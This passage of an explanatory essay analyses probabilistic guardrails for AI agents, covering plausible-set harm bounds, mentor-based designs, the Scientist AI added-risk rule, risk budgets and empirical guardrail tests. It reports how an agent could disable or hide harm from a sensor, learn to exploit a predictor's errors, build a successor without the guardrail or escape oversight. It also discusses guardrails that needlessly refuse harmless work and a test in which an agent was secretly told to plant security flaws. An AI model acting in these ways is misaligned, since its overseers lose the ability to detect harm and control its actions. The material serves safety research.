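Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, the first that it lands heads 70% of the time and the second that it lands heads 30% of the time. The harm is a tail on the next toss, so its true probability is 50%. With equal priors and an α of 0.01, the second theory drops out of the plausible set once heads lead tails by six. The upper probability of harm is then 30%, and a guardrail with a tolerance of 40% permits the toss. A fair coin is certain to produce such a lead eventually. Bengio and colleagues use a coin of this kind to show that the posterior may never settle and may swing forever between near certainty in one wrong theory and in the other.

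They note that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever listed theories are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This gives little protection against harm, because a theory can predict almost everything well and still be badly wrong about the rare event that the guardrail exists to prevent.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the assumption makes the guarantee circular. The source is weak, because it is an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, but the argument is worth answering. Confirming that the true theory is on the list would require checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate in every respect that affects harm. Anyone who could do that would already have solved most of the safety problem.

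The charge of circularity is overstated, because a developer can make the list very broad without checking any particular theory on it. The list could contain every theory that a computer program can express, with shorter programs getting higher priors. But the true theory may then have a tiny prior, which requires a tiny α. If the shortest program for the true theory is 100 bits long, its prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a guarantee at δ = 0.05 needs α below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small lets in so many theories that the set will probably contain some theory in which almost any new action ends in disaster.

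In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an AI agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. The proof doesn't rule out a guardrail that estimates probabilities and accepts some needless refusals. Their other objection, that guaranteed-safe designs work only if someone can first specify the danger, is harder for Bengio and colleagues to answer.

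### If nobody records the harm

The guardrail needs some process that produces information about harm, but not a written definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work and analyse how it could fail. For example, one theory might set the harm variable to 1 when harm has occurred, while another sets it to 1 when a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

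If the sensor fails, or the agent disables it, the record fits the second theory better. Suppose the sensor reports no harm after an accident. If that report had a 1% chance under the first theory and a 100% chance under the second, this single report cuts the odds in favour of the first theory by a factor of 100. From then on, the guarantee covers only recorded harm, so an agent that can hide harm from the sensor can meet any tolerance.

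The guardrail offers some protection before the first failure. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to be in the plausible set until then. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This works only if α is very small, which also makes the guardrail refuse so much.

### Who supplies the posteriors

A computer can calculate all 1,024 posteriors exactly in the bandit, but nobody knows how to do this for an AI system acting in the world. In a post introducing the work on an AI safety forum, one of Bengio's co-authors agrees that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

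In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors. More computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true values without more data, so safety could improve as computing power grows. But finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. The network will also make errors, and an agent that gains from having its proposals approved might learn to find them. Taking a maximum over many estimates makes some errors worse, since one mistakenly high estimate is enough to block a harmless action.

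### Theories about part of the world

A theory that covers everything the system might observe is too large to write down, let alone compare with millions of others. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen propose theories that each predict only some observations. A weather model, for example, would make predictions only when the next observation concerns the weather. Engineers could then check each model separately and reuse it in other systems.

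Burgess has proved that if the list contains one accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at times when that model is active. A harm bound also holds at those times with probability 1 − δ. When Burgess presented the work, they had not yet proved that the bound eventually becomes tight. A bound that never tightens could keep blocking harmless actions indefinitely.

Partial models make the true-theory assumption much easier to satisfy, because the list needs an accurate model only of the part of the world where the harm might happen. But if an action's danger depends on something that no accurate model covers, such as how a rival company will respond, the guarantee doesn't apply to that danger.

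### Evidence that never arrives

More data cannot eliminate every needless refusal, because blocking an action prevents anyone from observing its results. Suppose a false theory matches the true one except that it predicts a disaster if the agent pulls a certain lever. Until someone pulls the lever, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes. If the false theory is in the plausible set, the guardrail blocks the lever, which keeps the theory in the set. The bandit is a mild case because pulling one arm gives information about others. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as their first open question.

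One partial cure is a better judge of which actions are harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses an agent that maximises

U(a) − λΔ(a)

where U is the usefulness of the action, Δ is a score from an overseer that should be higher for more worrying actions, and λ sets how much the score counts. Suppose a safe baseline action scores 0, every harmful action scores at least κ, and no action is more useful than the baseline by more than B. Any λ above B/κ then makes every harmful action worse than the baseline. If B is 10 and κ is 0.5, λ has to be above 20. If the overseer is ten times worse at picking out harmful actions, so that κ is 0.05, λ has to be above 200. A harmless action with a gain of 2 and a score of 0.04 would pass at a λ just above 20, but not at 200. Like the penalties discussed earlier, this rule counts benefits but needs a common scale for usefulness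 and worry.

Another option is for the guardrail to compare the risk of answering with the risk of abstaining, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) does. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor, a trusted person or program that can act in the agent's place. If the mentor knows that the lever is safe and pulls it, the false theory loses its support. A mentor is also a better default than ending the episode, because the work still gets done.

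### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove results about how a mentor can help one idealised agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has, by its own estimate, little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor acts in its place whenever the agent predicts that its best policy has a value of −1 or below.

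This override is close to a threshold rule. If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on, the predicted value is at most

1 − (L + 1)q

which is −1 or less when q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant that checks the probability of such a disaster directly. The probability is an average over all the agent's theories, not the highest in a plausible set. The caution comes from the very low tolerance and from a prior so broad that it always gives some weight to disaster after an unprecedented event.

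That weight depends on how simple the event is. The prior includes environments that behave normally until some event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. If a short program can recognise the event, a short program can also describe such an environment, so its prior probability is relatively high. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against that environment.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event. By the safety theorem, if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has. Nobody has to label the event as harmful, and the mentors need only know one safe action at a time rather than recognise every dangerous one. The result holds however much prior weight the true environment has, but the agent's safety still depends on the mentors, since it may eventually copy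 anything dangerous they do.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. For any small ε, the number of steps among the first T at which it does noticeably worse grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps shrinks toward zero. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 design similarly took the worst case over a set of world models. Its performance guarantee covered only one mentor and gave no rate of learning, and its safety bound was looser.

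These guarantees can require a lot of a mentor's time. The agent learns what the mentors know by handing control to one of them at random moments, for periods that slowly get longer. On the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99 (each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before), mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion. Safety handovers add to this. Their expected number is limited however long the agent runs, but the limit is proportional to L. With L at 999 and a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, the limit is about 6.9 million steps.

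Guarding against more complicated dangers makes this worse. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the safety theorem requires. Doubling L also doubles the limit on safety handovers and roughly quadruples the largest terms in the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and nobody has yet tested an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the guardrail, and that a mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

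The design also leaves the agent overcautious about new and beneficial actions, because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If no mentor knows how to produce a cure for a disease, but a simple program could recognise one, a large enough L would stop the agent from being the first to produce it. More capable or adventurous mentors would loosen this restriction, but someone would then have to show that those mentors are safe.

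## The Scientist AI guardrail: added risk, and risk over many permissions

The plausible-set guardrail refuses so much because one alarming theory is enough to block an action. Bengio has since helped design a guardrail that uses a single overall probability of harm and measures how much an action would add to it. This removes some causes of needless refusal, but it gives up the protection of judging each action by the worst plausible case. Because the guardrail checks one output at a time, the small risks of many permitted outputs can still add up to a large one.

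### From any reasonable reading to one probability

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to check the actions of other AI systems. It would block an action if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

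The part about interpretations resembles an upper probability, but the set contains readings of an instruction instead of theories about the world. Suppose an assistant must not expose private data, and a user asks it to publish a list of club members. The list is harmless if "private data" means medical records and home addresses, but it breaks the rule if the term includes names, and that one reading is enough to block publication.

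Bengio and colleagues also give a step-by-step version, which can be stricter than taking the highest probability under any single reading. The guardrail lists the plausible readings, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and compares that probability with the threshold. If an action has a 3% chance of violating each of three readings, the highest single probability is 3%, but the chance of violating at least one could be as high as 9%. If the guardrail refuses the action, a simpler AI system with narrower powers could take over, or a person could decide.

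The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a trained predictor's estimate of one posterior probability of harm, which averages over everything the data leave uncertain, including what the safety rule means. It doesn't take a maximum over readings or theories, so an unlikely one can no longer block an action by itself unless the harm it predicts is large enough to move the average. The developer also doesn't have to work out a plausible set.

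The drawback is that the guardrail has no protection against a bad posterior. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.1% and predicts disaster with certainty, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average probability of harm. The paper's safety argument measures harm by the posterior, not by what actually happens, and excludes honest mistakes that result from too little data.

### The risk that an answer adds

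The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For each proposed output, the predictor estimates the probability of a harm H if the system releases the output, and again if the system abstains. The guardrail withholds the output when

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

This α is a limit on added risk and has nothing to do with the α that defined the plausible set.

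Comparing the risk of an output with the risk of abstaining prevents refusals that wouldn't reduce the risk. Suppose H is a major cyberattack somewhere in the world this year, with a probability of 5% whatever the system does. A fixed cap of 1% would block every answer, even a cake recipe. The new rule would allow the recipe because it adds no risk.

If the probability of harm under abstention is b, the rule amounts to a cap on the probability of harm after release, but the cap moves with b:

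cap = b·e^α / (1 − b + b·e^α)

| Probability of harm if withheld | Cap on the probability if released, with α = 1 | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 in a million |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 percentage points |

Very different increases in the probability of harm can look similar in log-odds. Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, and going from 10% to 50% adds 2.20. If α were 2.25, the guardrail would block the first increase and permit the second, although the second adds over 44,000 times as much probability of harm.

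The scale has some merit when the harm is a catastrophe. A tenfold increase in a tiny chance of human extinction is serious, even if the chance stays below an ordinary cap of 1%. But a rule that lets the chance of a disaster rise from 10% to 50% needs a second limit, on the increase in probability.

The paper also replaces probabilities below some small ε with ε, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. It does not specify a value for ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, then 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 both become 1 in 10,000, so a rise from the first to the second counts as no increase.

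Measuring only added risk creates another problem when several systems could cause the same harm. Suppose two companies' AI systems receive a request for the same dangerous instructions, and an answer from either would be enough to cause the harm. If each system's guardrail predicts that the other system will answer, it estimates that an answer from its own system adds almost no risk, and both systems release the instructions. A fixed cap would block both answers. The paper gives a guarantee for a single predictor and leaves interactions between several to future work.

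The rule is still an upper-probability rule in a limited sense, because developers are supposed to set α low enough to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. If each log-odds estimate can be wrong by up to e, the difference between two of them can be wrong by up to 2e. To keep the true difference below a limit A, a developer would therefore set α at A − 2e. The guardrail then permits an output only if the added risk is below A for every value within the margin of error. That margin covers errors in calculating the posterior, whereas the plausible set also covered doubts about which theory is true.

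### When refusal is the dangerous option

The comparison assumes that abstaining is the conservative option. According to the paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks, and an AI agent needs a cautious default action.

The assumption matters in an emergency. Suppose someone is having a severe allergic reaction, and a bystander asks an AI system how to use an adrenaline injector. The patient has a 20% chance of dying without an answer and a 2% chance with a correct one. If H is the patient's death, a fixed cap of 1% blocks the answer and leaves the patient with a 20% risk. The added-risk rule allows the answer because it makes death less likely.

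The result changes if the developer defines H as an injury caused by the system's advice. The answer might raise the probability of H from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which adds 4.6 to the log-odds. Because this exceeds an α of 1, the guardrail blocks the answer, even though the answer would probably save a life. The added-risk rule counts only one kind of benefit, a reduction in the probability of H.

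Even when H is the patient's death, a dangerous default makes the rule too lenient towards bad answers. Suppose wrong instructions would raise the chance of death from 20% to 35%. This adds only 0.77 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with α = 1 would release them.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that a guardrail should supply a safe action when it blocks a dangerous one. If an AI system is driving towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause a crash. They trained a guardrail on the outcomes of simulated drives to predict which steering commands would lead to a crash and replace them with better ones.

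In their tests, more drives reached the goal safely with this guardrail than with one that could only stop. The stop-only guardrail had the fewest crashes, but only because stopping ended the simulation, an option a moving car doesn't have. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail hardly helped, because that guardrail had learned to recognise only commands that would cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to recover.

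When the recovery guardrail did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The recovery guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover, and detected only 56% of the commands that led to failure. Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows whether a run ended safely, which many uses of AI agents lack.

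### Many small permissions

In the bandit experiment, 25 pulls could each pass a 10% cap and together carry a 93% risk of an explosion. Accumulated risk is harder to see under the added-risk rule because the baseline can include the risk added by earlier answers. Suppose a harm starts with a probability of 1 in a million, and each successive answer raises its log-odds by another 0.1. With α slightly above 0.1, every answer passes. The probability of harm is 2.2% after 100 answers and 99.8% after 200.

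The paper therefore defines a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. It caps how far the log-odds of harm when the system runs behind its guardrail can exceed the log-odds if the system never answered anything, so the baseline stays fixed. If A_safe is 1 and the baseline probability of harm is 1 in a million, the entire deployment may raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

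But the guardrail checks only α, one output at a time. It is a further assumption that the deployment as a whole stays within A_safe, and developers would have to verify this even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. The paper suggests giving each output a fixed share of A_safe or keeping a running budget, and leaves the details to future work.

Dividing the budget equally among answers becomes unworkable as their number grows. With 1,000 answers and an A_safe of 1, each answer may add 0.001, so the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1.001 in a million. A running budget makes more sense, because most answers add no risk and would use none of it. Small errors still matter, because a guardrail that rounded 0.00000001 to zero would allow a billion answers that each add that much, for a total of 10.

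Someone must also decide when the budget resets. If every conversation gets a new budget, nothing limits the total risk across conversations. If one budget covers the system's lifetime, trivial early answers can use it up and block a valuable answer later.

However, a budget lets the operator take benefits into account, which a cap on each action does not. Suppose an AI agent has a total risk budget of 10% and 25 possible tasks. Twenty are minor, with a gain of 1 and a risk of 0.4% each, and five are major, with a gain of 10 and a risk of 1.5% each. An equal split allows 0.4% per task, so it permits only the minor ones, for a total gain of 20. If the operator starts with the tasks that have the highest gain per unit of risk, the budget covers all five major tasks and six minor ones, for a total gain of 56. To do this, the operator has to put a value on each task and either know which tasks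 are coming or reserve some of the budget for them.

The paper's main theorem also involves accumulation. It bounds the probability that training happens to produce a predictor that understates harm. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is an upper limit on how much training can increase that share. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

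The argument for a small R is that a harm that needs many permissions also needs many errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper gives this figure only to convey scale and does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause are far more likely to occur together, as with the car whose badly aligned sensor pushed it towards the wall at every step. If the predictor has wrongly learned that one manipulative kind of reassurance is harmless, that single mistake could cause most of the 10,000.

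### Two skiers

The same difficulty arises in moral philosophy with absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on intentionally killing the innocent. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be doing it on purpose. A defender of the ban might allow the shot if the skier is very unlikely to be innocent.

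Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.8%.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories which give some reasons absolute priority face a problem however they treat risk. If a ban on killing innocent people covers every risk of killing one, it forbids almost everything people do. If it covers only killings that are certain to happen, it almost never applies. If it permits risks below some threshold, it leads to cases like the two skiers.

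One reply is that permissions often fail to combine, as when someone with £10 may spend it on lunch or on a book, but not both. The comparison is poor because buying lunch uses up the money, whereas shooting one skier does not change the chance that the other is innocent. A rule that considers one shot at a time therefore permits every step of a course of action that it forbids as a whole.

Another reply is to judge the whole course of action, as A_safe does. The first shot then makes the second forbidden, and the ten people on the second slope die even though the case for saving them is just as strong. Similarly, a surgeon whose operations each carry a 1% risk of death would have to retire after five to keep the total risk below 5%.

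Much of the trouble comes from measuring the chance of at least one harm. Shooting both skiers saves 20 people and kills an expected 0.08 innocent people, the same ratio as for one shot. When a harm can happen many times, it is usually better to use the expected number of harms for a given benefit, because a limit on the total mainly penalises people for doing more. Absolutists will object to weighing innocent lives against benefits at all, but they have already accepted a 4% chance of killing an innocent person to save ten others.

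The chance of at least one harm is the right measure for a harm that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Two of the paper's examples of H, an AI system's escape from human oversight and an extreme concentration of resources, could be harms that happen only once, so a limit on risk over the whole deployment suits them.

### A penalty that learns from its failures

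A penalty proportional to expected harm avoids the skier paradox, because if two independent acts are each worth their penalty, doing both is worth the combined penalty. The penalty needs the right weight, however, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to adjust the weight while the system is running.

After each action, the program observes a loss between 0 and 1 and changes λ, which sets how much the overseers' concern counts against an action's usefulness:

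new λ = old λ + η × (loss − r)

where r is the rate of harm that the developer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. With r at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action.

Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ_safe a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. If λ₀ is no more than λ_safe + η, the average loss over the first n actions is at most

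r + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

even if an adversary chooses the situations. With λ₀ at 0 and λ_safe at 3, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The proof assumes that the baseline action never does harm, so an unsafe default undermines this guarantee too.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each one, an AI agent wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the high-effort solution. The overseers' scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model. The low-effort solution was the baseline.

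| Method | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws at or below these two targets, but the overseers were little help in telling good solutions from bad ones. Ignoring them and using the high-effort solution for a random 9% of the problems, and the low-effort one for the rest, would also give an expected flaw rate of 5.0% and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. At the looser target, a similar random mix would solve about 18.5%.

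The penalty did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. An agent without oversight committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of its steps and averaged a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. An agent that always took the least harmful option averaged 35.0. Using the agent without oversight in some games and the least harmful one in the others would average about 46 at a 12.7% violation rate, so the overseers' scores helped here. With a target of 5%, the reward was 39.5, no better than such a mix.

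Unlike a cap, the penalty takes benefits into account, but its weight λ rises only after harm has happened and falls while nothing goes wrong. The paper acknowledges that this makes it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. At the settings above, a weight of 3 would reach zero after 200 harmless actions, and the agent would then ignore its overseers. A cap on each action's risk does not loosen after harmless actions, which is a good reason to keep one for catastrophes even where a penalty handles ordinary harms.

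### Tests in 2026

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the added-risk design in July, mentions experiments to test its assumptions but reports no results. The paper itself recommends no value for α or A_safe. It is unclear whether the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on quantitative safety guarantees, has set a numerical standard for accepting a system.

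Researchers have tested other guardrails for AI agents, with modest results. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes one that evaluates an agent's actions before they are carried out. Across 1,600 runs with four models, the guardrail reduced the share of unsafe runs from 10.6% to 7.7%. Having the agent revise rejected plans lowered the share to 7.1%, but this further drop could be due to chance. In system administration tasks, 16.5% of runs were still unsafe.

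*AgentGuard* (2026) also found that in 55 of 300 runs by a coding agent, an intervention left harmless work undone that the agent could have completed separately. The agent often abandoned the rest of the task after the guardrail stopped one action, so part of the loss came from how the agent responded to the refusal.
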